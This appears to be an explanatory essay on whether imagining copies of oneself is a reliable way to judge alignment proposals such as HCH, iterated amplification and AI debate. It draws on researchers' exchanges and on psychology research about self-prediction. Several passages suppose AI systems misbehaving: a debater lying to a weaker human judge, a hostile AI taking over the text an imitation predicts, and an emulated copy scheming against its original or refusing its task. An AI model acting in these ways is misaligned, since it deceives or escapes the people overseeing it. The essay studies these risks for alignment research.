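# How reliable is imagining copies of oneself as a method for judging alignment proposals?

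## What it means to judge a safety proposal by imagining copies of oneself

A researcher using the imagined-copies method pictures copies of themselves carrying out a proposal for making advanced AI safe, and judges from this whether the proposal would work. The method suits proposals in which a person, or an AI system trained to imitate a person, works through a hard problem by consulting or arguing with many copies of itself. Nobody can assemble a group of human copies to see how it performs, so people tend to imagine one instead.

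For example, *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that studies how to use machine learning for deliberation, asks readers to think of all the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then asks them to imagine that they can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated, and each has only 15 minutes of its own time, but they run so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. Ought concludes, "Clearly, you can do a lot more" this way. It cites no data for this, and "clearly" describes how the scenario seems to someone who has just imagined it.

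Ought then gives each assistant 100 assistants of its own. The original person and two layers of copies make 10,101 workers. Each works for at most 15 minutes, but together they work about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. It is much harder to picture whether all these short sessions could accomplish nearly as much as one person working for a year, and Ought left open which tasks would remain impossible.

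### HCH

The idealised version of this arrangement comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it.) *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

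An earlier essay of his, *implementing our considered judgment*, describes the same loop in the first person. He imagines spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools, plus an oracle that returns his own considered judgment on any other question he asks.

It isn't obvious that such a loop can produce an answer. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion ever stops, since if the real Hugh responds by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that the process fails if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because the simulations then continue forever without any Hugh thinking about the question. Hugh should make progress, though, if he answers what he can and splits up what he can't.

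Vaniver's example is a mathematical proof. Hugh can't see how to prove a conjecture directly, but he sees that he could prove it if he had three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C. He puts each to the machine as a separate question. The copy of Hugh who receives A can't prove it directly either, so he asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa proves it and sends the proof back up. Once the copy working on A has received a mix of proofs, disproofs and reports of no progress, he either writes up his conclusion about A or sends out further questions. Messages travel only up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts or finishes a job. Vaniver noted that copies in different branches might therefore prove the same useful lemma thousands of times, since they can't see each other's work.

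The commenter Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of processes, because the definition leaves open which human is copied and how long each copy gets to think. The definition also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Another commenter, cousin_it, observed that the machine might return a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano accepted that HCH has more than one solution unless the chains of questions end somewhere, and wrote that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

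### Iterated amplification, factored cognition and debate

Nobody can build HCH itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method meant to approximate it. Amplification means combining many calls to one limited agent into a more capable system. In the paper's version, a human H breaks a question into subquestions, has several copies of an AI model X answer them, and composes a final answer. X then learns by ordinary supervised training to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together. At the start X answers at random, so H has to work out the answers without useful help. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. Repeating this cycle is called iterated amplification, and if all goes well X ends up approximating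 "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

The link to Hugh is closest in a variant that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification. In this variant, Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). If training ever produced a model M that matched Amp(M) exactly, M would answer every question as the human would with access to M, which is the definition of HCH.

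Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after k rounds of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. This splits into two easier questions, where half the rounds would take the item and where the other half would take it from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of H, and they wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They said their key assumption was that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The team needn't be efficient, because the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one. As evidence that teams can do better, they cited human organisations, which often outperform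 individuals.

This approach relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small, self-contained tasks that different workers solve separately. Ought describes the workers as contributing without knowing the big picture. Mathematics suits this well because a lemma means the same thing to every reader. Christiano and colleagues also work through a harder example, comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness then splits into questions about particular routes and groups of riders, and the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, each of which can be split again. At every level somebody has to weigh the answers against each other, which takes value judgements as well as facts. They acknowledge in the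 same paper that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem whole.

In debate, the copies argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, weaker than either system, decides which one gave the most useful true information. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place. The hope is that two strong players, each looking for the other's weakest point, will steer the exchange to the one line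 of argument that matters. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical matter for any given setting.

Irving and colleagues support this hope with a theorem, which they offer only as an analogy. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. By checking a single proposed answer, H can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. In a debate, the claim at issue takes the form "there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, there is a further statement z…", and H needs to check only the one sequence of statements that the debaters make. With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, this settles any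 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observed that the original scheme assumed an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and designed new rules under which a polynomial number is enough. Work on the proposal continues in papers such as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

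### Why the proposals use copies

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, starts from a trade-off between capability and safety. If developers reward an AI system for the consequences of its actions and let it work out which actions to take, it might become far more capable than any person. But the reward would only approximate what people care about, and a powerful system pursuing even a close approximation could cause a disaster. If developers instead train the system to do what a trusted person would do, its behaviour stays within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits its abilities to the human range.

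The proposed solution is to run many copies of a model that imitates a personal assistant. Each copy is no cleverer than the assistant, but it runs faster. One copy finds a time for the client's weekly meeting while another works out what to order for lunch and another balances the budget. Since each copy still acts as a human assistant would, "we can hope", in the words of the summary, that the group keeps the person's aims while exceeding the person's abilities.

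The hope can come true only if both the copying and the combining preserve those aims. The summary adds that at least some people must be above a certain threshold of general ability. People above it could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could, given unlimited time and memory and helpers as intelligent as themselves. No records exist of people working under those conditions, and this is where researchers are most tempted to ask whether they could do it themselves.

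In debate, by contrast, the training rewards winning, so nothing about the set-up makes a debater inherit a trusted person's aims. Irving and colleagues want the two sides evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other can't refute. Running the same model on both sides is an easy way to match them. A researcher imagining this case has to picture one copy of themselves arguing honestly and another doing its best to mislead.

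### Why introspection looks like good evidence

Psychologists use the term mental simulation for predicting an outcome by imagining it unfold rather than by consulting records or a theory. For example, someone can judge whether a sofa will fit around the bend in a staircase by picturing it turning instead of measuring it. The imagined-copies method is a mental simulation of one's own mind, in which a person judges a safety proposal by imagining how copies of themselves would behave under it.

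Imagining copies of oneself is usually also an intuition pump. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined that term for a thought experiment that uses intuition to lead its audience to a particular conclusion. He applied it to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. Most people feel at once that nobody in the room understands Chinese. Dennett objected that the description makes some of its important implications hard to imagine, so people leave them out. A story about copies carries a similar risk. A reader who can easily picture one Hugh handing a lemma to another, but not ten thousand Hughs, may well judge the larger group by imagining only two.

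Still, this thought experiment has an advantage over Searle's, because researchers can predict what the copies would do by consulting their own minds. To predict how a stranger would tackle lemma A, a researcher needs to work out what the stranger knows, how stubborn they are, and whether they would admit to being stuck. A copy has the researcher's own mathematical training and bad habits, and people predict their own behaviour every day and are often right. The story also stipulates that the copies are as well motivated as the original, so the researcher can ignore the rivalries that make real organisations hard to predict. The exercise therefore feels more like a trial run than a guess.

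The imaginer and the copy share a mind, but they are in different situations. The imaginer spends perhaps a minute on what would take the copy a day, and can see the whole tree, whereas the copy has only one question and whatever came with it.

### The inference in five steps

The inference from "I can picture this working" to "the AI system will work" depends on five separate claims, all of which must be true. A pessimistic verdict requires only one of them to fail, but a researcher who has merely pictured that failure has the same kind of evidence as one who has pictured success. Hugh's proof can serve as the example throughout.

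1. **What one copy would do in its allotted time.** Someone has to predict that the Hugh who receives lemma A will, within his 15 minutes or his day, either prove it or find a good way to split it. This is where introspection has the most to go on, since the prediction concerns one familiar person doing one job.

2. **What survives being passed on in notes.** The Hugh who proved Aa had reasons for trying that route and a sense of which steps were shaky. The Hugh above him gets only what he wrote down. In the researcher's imagination both men draw on a single memory, so the loss is easy to overlook.

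3. **What pooled identical judgements are worth.** Suppose ten Hughs check the finished proof and all ten approve it. If Hugh tends to miss a certain kind of error, they have probably all missed it, and their agreement says less than the agreement of ten different mathematicians would.

4. **How the whole organisation performs.** Every Hugh might do his own part competently while the tree as a whole proves the wrong lemmas, or proves the right one a thousand times over. Debate adds a harder version of the problem, in which one Hugh has orders to defend a false proof and the other has to expose the flaw to a judge who understands less than either of them.

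5. **Whether a result about human copies holds for the AI that developers actually build.** A real system would contain no Hughs, only a model trained to approximate what a tree of them would say. Christiano and colleagues note that training discards the tree, and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. Even a correct prediction about ten thousand human copies would therefore leave open what the model does.

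## What researchers concluded when they imagined copies of themselves

Researchers who imagine groups of copies of themselves have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about groups that sound almost identical. Most of the recorded cases come from comment threads and annotated exchanges. These are informal, but somebody was usually there to ask exactly what the other person was picturing.

### Copies who live for one day

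The commenter cousin_it found it hard to have any intuition about HCH without resource limits, and asked Christiano to name the hardest problem that a smaller version could solve. In that version, there are ten levels, and each person has one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. Christiano replied that it depended on the human, but guessed that the group could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers. A pointer is a short reference, like a file name, that one copy can pass to another without reading everything it refers to. Christiano added that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

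If the person at the top counts as the first level, the group contains 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to a billion, or 1,111,111,111 people. Together they work about 1.1 billion days, or 3 million years, which is almost certainly more than all the physicists up to Einstein's time worked. But any path from the top of the tree to the bottom passes through only ten people, who have ten days of thought between them. Nine in ten of the workers are on the bottom level, where each has a single day, no calculus and nobody to ask.

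cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels. Nobody answered in the thread. The question deserved an answer, because it is hard to get from a total of 3 million years to general relativity without knowing what somebody does on a particular Tuesday. Take the person at the top. They wake up knowing no calculus, and by evening they must hand in a theory of gravity that depends on the calculus of curved spaces. Either they learn enough mathematics during the day to judge the reports that come back to them, or they copy out an answer that they can't follow.

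The figure of ten days also depends on each copy sending its ten questions at once. If a copy asks them one at a time, it can include the answer to the first question in the second, so whoever receives the second can build on that answer. If every copy did this, a single line of thought could in principle run through all 1.1 billion days.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls the simplest version of this iteration, and writes it for three calls to a human H as

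f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

In the innermost call, which runs first, H receives the problem x, the number of calls still to come (two) and an empty starting text, and produces a partial answer. The next call receives that partial answer with one call still to come, and the last call completes the answer. Ought requires each H to be able to read and write the notes within the available time. In Christiano's example, the line of thought can therefore be very long, but a person who starts the morning without knowing calculus must be able to use every step of it by the evening. Pointers reduce how much each copy has to read, but they don't help it understand the part it needs.

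Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had put a similar case to Christiano some months earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) presented his objections alongside Christiano's replies and warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. Christiano had told him to imagine people who live for a single day and send messages to one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment.

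Yudkowsky then made his agents bright but untaught. They start the day knowing arithmetic and can just about understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of these agents would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training a neural network that takes account of how the slope of its error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it, whereas people can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration. He doubted that any metaphor could explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design, and thought that a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with such a metaphor.

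He did allow that the agents might succeed without understanding what they were doing. They could follow rules for writing symbols, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine (a simple model of a general-purpose computer), and the program they were running might be highly intelligent. But their good intentions would then no longer protect anybody, because agents who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the system is using it for good or for evil. The same problem applies to Christiano's person at the top of the tree, copying out the equations of general relativity. That would be a success as a test of ability, but close to useless as a way of carrying a trusted person's judgement into a more capable system.

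Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He hoped to start with weak agents that weren't optimising for anything harmful, and to combine them without introducing harmful optimisation. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful process, and that amplification would then have failed. To find out whether the agents could do the work at all, he proposed to "actually run the experiment". The experiment couldn't involve Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought he could find tasks that looked even harder to him. First he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail.

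That seems the right reply to the objection "I don't see how". Yudkowsky had given a reason for his doubt, the missing metaphor, but much of his case rested on what he couldn't picture. Christiano's guess about general relativity also depended on imagination, since it rested on what he could picture.

Yudkowsky's verdict also depended on the kind of copies he imagined. He granted that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, though it might still go wrong as a civilisation. But he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Lifespan might matter so much because people need time to learn what others already know. People in real civilisations are also born knowing nothing and leave notes for their successors, but a physicist can spend twenty years learning what earlier people wrote and still have decades to add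 to it. When catching up takes longer than a copy's life, adding more copies helps only if somebody can find parts of the problem that require no more than a day's learning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky gave the example of a neural network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, but eventually stops improving. Training a second network to jump straight to the first one's later states, and then repeating the process, would never get past that ceiling, because the training uses no outside information about which moves win games. Christiano didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that humans, even those with only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Richard Kennaway was less hopeful, commenting on Christiano's post that at best Hugh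 gets the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. No one can tell from memory how good that answer would be after three million years.

### Whether an imitation would succeed wherever its researchers could

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, has an argument that seems not to require imagining how the copies would spend their days. She reasoned that if people could plausibly find a solution to the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them would find it too. If the imitation is doomed to produce a bad solution, the researchers' own work is too, for the same reason.

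She was answering Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, who had imagined a version of HCH in which each simulated person works for about two weeks. Steiner feared that messages passed through many copies would drift towards whatever that person found catchy or persuasive. He accepted that imitation humans could in theory do any research that humans can, but he thought HCH differed in important ways from a researcher who goes to bed and carries on the next morning. Every copy has the same psychology, so if the person is stuck in an unproductive frame of mind, all the copies are too. The messages between copies are also tiny compared with everything a person's brain carries over from one day to the next. And each copy is expected to return an answer, whereas a researcher doesn't expect one from their own brain the next morning.

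Kosoy answered the last point by describing a procedure. Somebody asks a copy for the most useful thoughts about alignment it can produce in N rounds. If N is 1, the copy thinks for its allotted time and writes down its ideas. If N is larger, it asks another copy the same question with N − 1 in place of N, studies the reply, and spends the rest of its time improving on it. The answer can therefore be a notebook of half-finished ideas. Kosoy admitted that learning from a text takes more effort than remembering, and that a copy would lose intuitions its predecessor couldn't put into words, but she thought these were the only added drawbacks.

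Kosoy suggested that a copy with two weeks could spend the first week learning the context and the second making progress. In her example of a million rounds, this would give a million weeks of progress, or about 19,000 years. But this assumes that the last copy can absorb in one week everything useful that the previous 999,999 have written. If the reading grows to fill both weeks, progress stops, however many rounds are left. Kosoy's remedy was to give each copy more time.

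To avoid relying on one person's psychology, Kosoy proposed imitating several people, perhaps the whole community that works on catastrophic risks from AI, with its members posting on a forum. She wouldn't include the whole world, because of a danger specific to imitation. A system that predicts what people will write has to allow for the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and is doing the writing, in which case an accurate prediction would contain that AI's output. Kosoy later added that she had underestimated this problem, because a takeover would probably be much more likely by the time anyone could build the imitation than when she wrote, and amplification multiplies the risk.

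Kosoy's argument is the least introspective of these cases, and I think the most persuasive, because it appeals to what real researchers might achieve under familiar conditions. Its weakness is the phrase "sufficiently reliable and amplified", which assumes most of what Yudkowsky and Steiner doubt. The argument also doesn't identify the right people to copy, and one group of researchers might be able to solve the problem while another never would. Each answer to Steiner also makes the imagined system look more like a research community and less like HCH. Kosoy agreed that factored cognition differs greatly from how people do research, and said that the argument didn't need factored cognition.

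### Copies who refuse and copies who cooperate

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thought HCH was hopeless because real organisations split up their work so badly. He had never pictured a tree of John Wentworths until a discussion with another researcher, Rohin Shah, prompted him to try. The copies he imagined mostly refused, politely, to take part. They might be willing to test the arrangement, but he thought the output would probably be something like "lol nope".

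Wentworth imagined the same people doing well in a different arrangement, something like a simulated society. He expected them to form many small teams working in person, talk between teams on forums, and offer bounties for solving problems. He would be much more optimistic if they could also run experiments. If they couldn't, he expected them to put a huge part of their effort into finding other ways to keep their work grounded in reality.

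Shah imagined a coalition of copies of himself and thought it would do much better than he would alone, provided that the copies had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it to their needs. He found a giant number of copies much harder to picture, but when he tried, it mostly felt as if it would probably go fine. He noted that if each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. His feeling can't have come from picturing an organisation of that size in any detail. However, he had correctly predicted the poor result of an experiment in which people passed programming problems along a chain.

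The two men disagreed less about small groups. Wentworth also thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he did alone. He thought a larger group would basically do fine, mainly because it wouldn't end up using very many of the copies.

They also meant different things by a copy. Wentworth copied a whole person, including that person's low opinion of HCH. Shah meant an AI system with roughly human-level competence that is just trying to do the task, without all the other things a human wants, and such a system doesn't mutiny. To some extent, each researcher's conclusion reflected the opinion he started with. Wentworth already believed that HCH wouldn't work, and so did his imagined copies, so their mutiny is weak evidence about what the tree could achieve. Shah's cooperative Rohins are weak evidence for the same reason, since they presumably share his optimism about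 protocols.

Wentworth had a different reason to be very suspicious of the favorable half of his result, that copies of himself would know how to avoid the usual failures. He expected most people to think that a bureaucracy or society made up of themselves would work better than existing ones. He also expected most of them to be wrong, because existing bureaucracies are generally made up of fairly average people.

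He had no survey to support this, and the argument doesn't show that a group of copies would do badly. A real office contains many different people, and Wentworth and his critics dispute how much of the trouble comes from their differences. But if nearly everybody feels that a society of themselves would work, including the people for whom it wouldn't, then a researcher can learn very little from having that feeling. This seems to me a better reason for doubt than the mutiny, since it doesn't depend on what anyone already thinks of HCH.

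### Whether a copy would stay loyal

The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses an imagined copy of its author to judge whether such a copy would remain loyal. The copy is a computer emulation made from a scan of the author's brain, and it can think much faster than the original. The author wouldn't exploit the copy for labour, and doesn't think they would scheme against their original if they were the copy. They already practise for being the copy, half seriously, by not squishing bugs.

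The essay's weaker claim is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, so it would protect the person and wouldn't take them apart for their atoms. The author is confident of this and has never seen a solid argument against it. The stronger claim is that a copy could act almost perfectly on the wishes its original had before the copying, which the author thinks is approximately true of some people but not all. They accept that torture could turn almost any copy against its original, and that running a copy 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might drive it insane. They also expect a copy to drift over time unless it keeps studying the person it came from.

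One commenter suspected that a copy of them running much faster would soon diverge from them, because their own values had changed over the past ten years. At 100 times normal speed, which the author mentions as a possible gain for alignment research, a copy would live through ten years in about 37 days. At 10,000 times, it would do so in less than nine hours.

The author answered that people usually endorse the way their values change, and that they felt protective of the person they had been 10 or 15 years before. The commenter replied that anyone who now holds the new values would naturally see it that way, and guessed that 70% of the effect was people valuing what they currently value, 20% was a tendency to justify past decisions, and only 10% was real consistency. A proper test would ask the earlier self whether the later self's values were an improvement. The author insisted that their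 past self would approve, but this was the later self's judgment, made from memory.

The percentages are invented, but I think the commenter is right about the test. In the uploading story, the original is in the position of the earlier self, who has to live with whatever the later one decides. Affection for one's younger self supports the weaker claim, since someone who feels it probably wouldn't want that younger person dead. It gives much less support to the stronger claim, because most adults are fond of the child they once were without feeling bound by that child's plans.

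Loyalty also doesn't help if the original is dangerous. Another commenter described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. A faithful copy of him would do the same. The author proposed emulating a fairly large number of people, who could band together against the bad ones as people do now. This may be a reasonable answer, but it depends on how a society of different people would behave, and the author can't learn that by asking "What would I do?"

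### The settings behind the verdicts

The table sets out what each person imagined, including the details they left open.

| Imagined group | Time per copy | Memory and messages | Freedom to reorganise | Person copied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's ten-level tree | One day | Fresh start, with pointers | Ten questions each, ten levels | Unnamed human without calculus | Might reach general relativity |
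| Yudkowsky's one-day agents | One day | Fresh start, message size unstated | Unstated | Bright person who knows arithmetic | Hard to see how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation |
| Yudkowsky's civilisation of Pauls | A long life | Lasting memory implied | Unstated | Christiano | Could do nice things |
| Steiner's HCH | About two weeks | Fresh start, narrow messages | Fixed tree | One person | Answers likely to get worse |
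| Kosoy's imitated researchers | Two weeks or more | Notes from earlier rounds | Could share a forum | Perhaps a whole research community | Would succeed if the people could |
| Wentworth's tree | A short time | Questions and answers only | None | Wentworth, with his opinions | Would refuse |
| Wentworth's society | Unstated | Work in person, forums | Almost complete | Wentworth | Would be fine |
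| Shah's coalition | Enough to learn a protocol | Unstated | Can change the protocol | Shah | Much better than one Shah |
| Emulation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* | Open-ended, at high speed | Continuous memory | Unstated | The author | Would stay loyal |

Wentworth's two scenarios are the easiest to compare because the person stays the same. Once the copies can organise themselves and talk freely, they stop refusing and do well. Yudkowsky's scenarios change both how long the copies live and who is copied, so they don't show which matters more. In Steiner's exchange with Kosoy, nearly all the change in the conclusion comes from message size and who is copied. Kosoy gives the copies fuller notes and more time to read them, and replaces one person with many.

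The difference between Christiano's tree and Yudkowsky's agents is harder to explain this way, because in both cases the copies live for one day and start without knowing calculus. Pointers explain some of it. The two men also wanted different things from the group. Christiano was asked only how hard a problem it could solve, while Yudkowsky wanted the agents to understand the solution well enough for their good intentions to affect it.

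A researcher can't choose the most favourable value in every column, because a longer life gives a copy time to learn but also gives its values time to change. A copy that lives for one day has little time to drift away from its original, but it also has too little time to learn a subject such as calculus. Long lives may also be impractical. As Yudkowsky understood Christiano's plan, the simulated people could work for only a day, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. That would rule out the civilisation of long-lived Pauls, and it would make examples of Kosoy's longer rounds slow to collect. Wentworth's self-organising society is even further from the fixed routine of questions and answers that iterated amplification is meant to train.

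Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky couldn't see one consistent set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate, but he thought that most of them would also affect the alternatives, and that nobody had yet tried to solve them directly for long enough to justify giving up.

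## Predicting what one copy would do and how long it would take

Christiano's ten-level tree, Kosoy's notebook of half-finished ideas and Wentworth's refusing copies all start with a guess about what one person would do in one sitting. Nobody can check such a guess about a copy, but psychologists have often asked people to predict their own behaviour and then observed what they did.

### Using one's own mind as a model

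Two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, and the other left five minutes ago. Most people expect the second traveller to be more upset, but philosophers disagree about how they arrive at this. According to the "theory theory", people have a rough theory of human psychology, which includes something about near misses. According to the simulation theory, people imagine being each traveller, notice how annoyed they become, and ascribe that annoyance to the traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that they need no general information about how minds work, because they go through the process in their own minds.

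Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the idea independently in 1986. Gordon called it simulation and Heal called it replication. Alvin Goldman, another early defender, conceived of simulation differently (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), giving introspection a larger role. In his version, people must recognise a state such as annoyance in themselves before they can ascribe it to somebody else, so their predictions also depend on how well they recognise their own mental states.

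If people do predict one another in this way, a good prediction has three requirements. The predictor's mind must work like the target's in the relevant respects. The predictor must start from the inputs that the target will actually receive. The predictor must also keep out anything that the target doesn't know or feel, which Goldman called quarantine. A copy meets the first requirement by stipulation. The other two are as hard to meet for a copy as for a stranger, and perhaps harder, since it is easier to forget that a copy may know different things.

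Suppose Hugh tries to predict what a copy of himself would do if the copy woke with ten minutes to work and a slip of paper stating lemma Ab. Hugh knows which conjecture the lemma is meant to help prove and why he split the problem in three. He also remembers that induction worked on a similar lemma last week. The copy has only the slip, so he may spend the first three minutes working out whether n starts at zero or one, and another two wondering whether the lemma is supposed to be true. If Hugh predicts that the copy will try induction, he may well be drawing on last week's proof, which the copy has never seen.

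The inputs also differ. Hugh is imagining a countdown, while the copy is working under one and may have just learned that he is a copy. Hugh can assume the copy would be a bit rattled, but he has never been in that position, so he has to guess how rattled the copy would be and how that would affect the copy's algebra.

Critics of simulation theory often cited cases in which people mispredict others, such as a lottery experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Office workers who had chosen their own one-dollar ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. People who hear about the experiment tend not to expect such a gap. The critics argued that if people predicted by running the same mental processes as the ticket holders, their predictions should show the same gap. Defenders replied that someone reading a two-line description doesn't get the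 same inputs as someone holding a ticket.

The evidence in this dispute is weaker than it once looked, because Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing Langer's effect in the 1990s. The defenders' reply matters more here, because it saves the theory by conceding that a simulation can fail whenever the imagined situation leaves out something in the real one. The person imagining it may have no way of noticing the omission.

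### How well people predict themselves

Hugh also has to rely on what he believes about his own habits, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one demonstration, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

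Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that seems plausible. If that's right, when Hugh says that his copy would look for a symmetry first because that's how he works, he may be applying a theory about himself rather than simulating the copy. An outsider who had watched him prove twenty lemmas might have a better theory.

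Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they thought were hidden. They also reanalysed a supporting experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, using statistics they considered more suitable, and concluded that its participants had some access to their own reasons. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have access, instead of whether they have any. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn still held that people can't access much of their own minds, including processes behind perception, personality and attitudes. They considered this lack of access a more common cause of failures of self-knowledge than attempts to push unwelcome thoughts away.

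People can predict their actions without knowing their reasons, though. A shopper might correctly predict that she'll buy the stockings on the right without knowing why. So the more direct test is to ask people what they will do and then see whether they do it.

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students, some weeks before a charity sold daffodils on campus, whether they would buy at least one and what share of their fellow students would. Of the students asked, 83% said they would, and the average estimate for their fellow students was 56%. After the sale, 43% reported buying one. The students had overestimated their fellow students' rate of buying by 13 points and their own by 40.

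The students knew far more about themselves than about anybody else, yet they predicted their own behavior less accurately. They presumably relied on their good intentions, which were real, and gave little weight to circumstances such as the rain, the queue or an empty wallet. A researcher could easily make the same mistake when predicting that their copies would work diligently, report their failures honestly and stay loyal to the original. These predictions are flattering, and the researcher making them knows their own intentions but not the circumstances the copies would face.

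Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested a different kind of forecast in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). They asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, so they could imagine the date. Others learned only how much one other woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's predictions were more accurate. Most participants still believed that the photograph and profile would be the better guide. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had the same result.

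These experiments were small, with 25 participants in the first and 88 in the second, and they tested predictions of feelings rather than work. Another woman's report may also be less useful when people's tastes differ more than they do over a short date. But the results still cast some doubt on the imagined-copies method. The women were predicting themselves a few minutes later, so they had the same minds as the people they were predicting, yet a report from a stranger who had been on the date helped them more than imagination did. For a copy with ten minutes and no context, the equivalent would be a report from another mathematician who had been given only a lemma and ten minutes.

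Self-prediction can also work well. People are often good at telling which of their tasks will take longer, or which of them will finish first, even when they misjudge how long the tasks will take. The best evidence comes from the same research that documents these errors.

### How long the work would take

In most versions of the thought experiment, each copy has a fixed time, such as Ought's 15 minutes or Christiano's one day, so the person imagining it has to judge what a copy could do in that time. Such judgements are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks ran late.

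For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honours theses. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit their thesis. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

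| | Average days from the call | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students missed their own worst-case date. The averages also understate how late the students were, because they leave out four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

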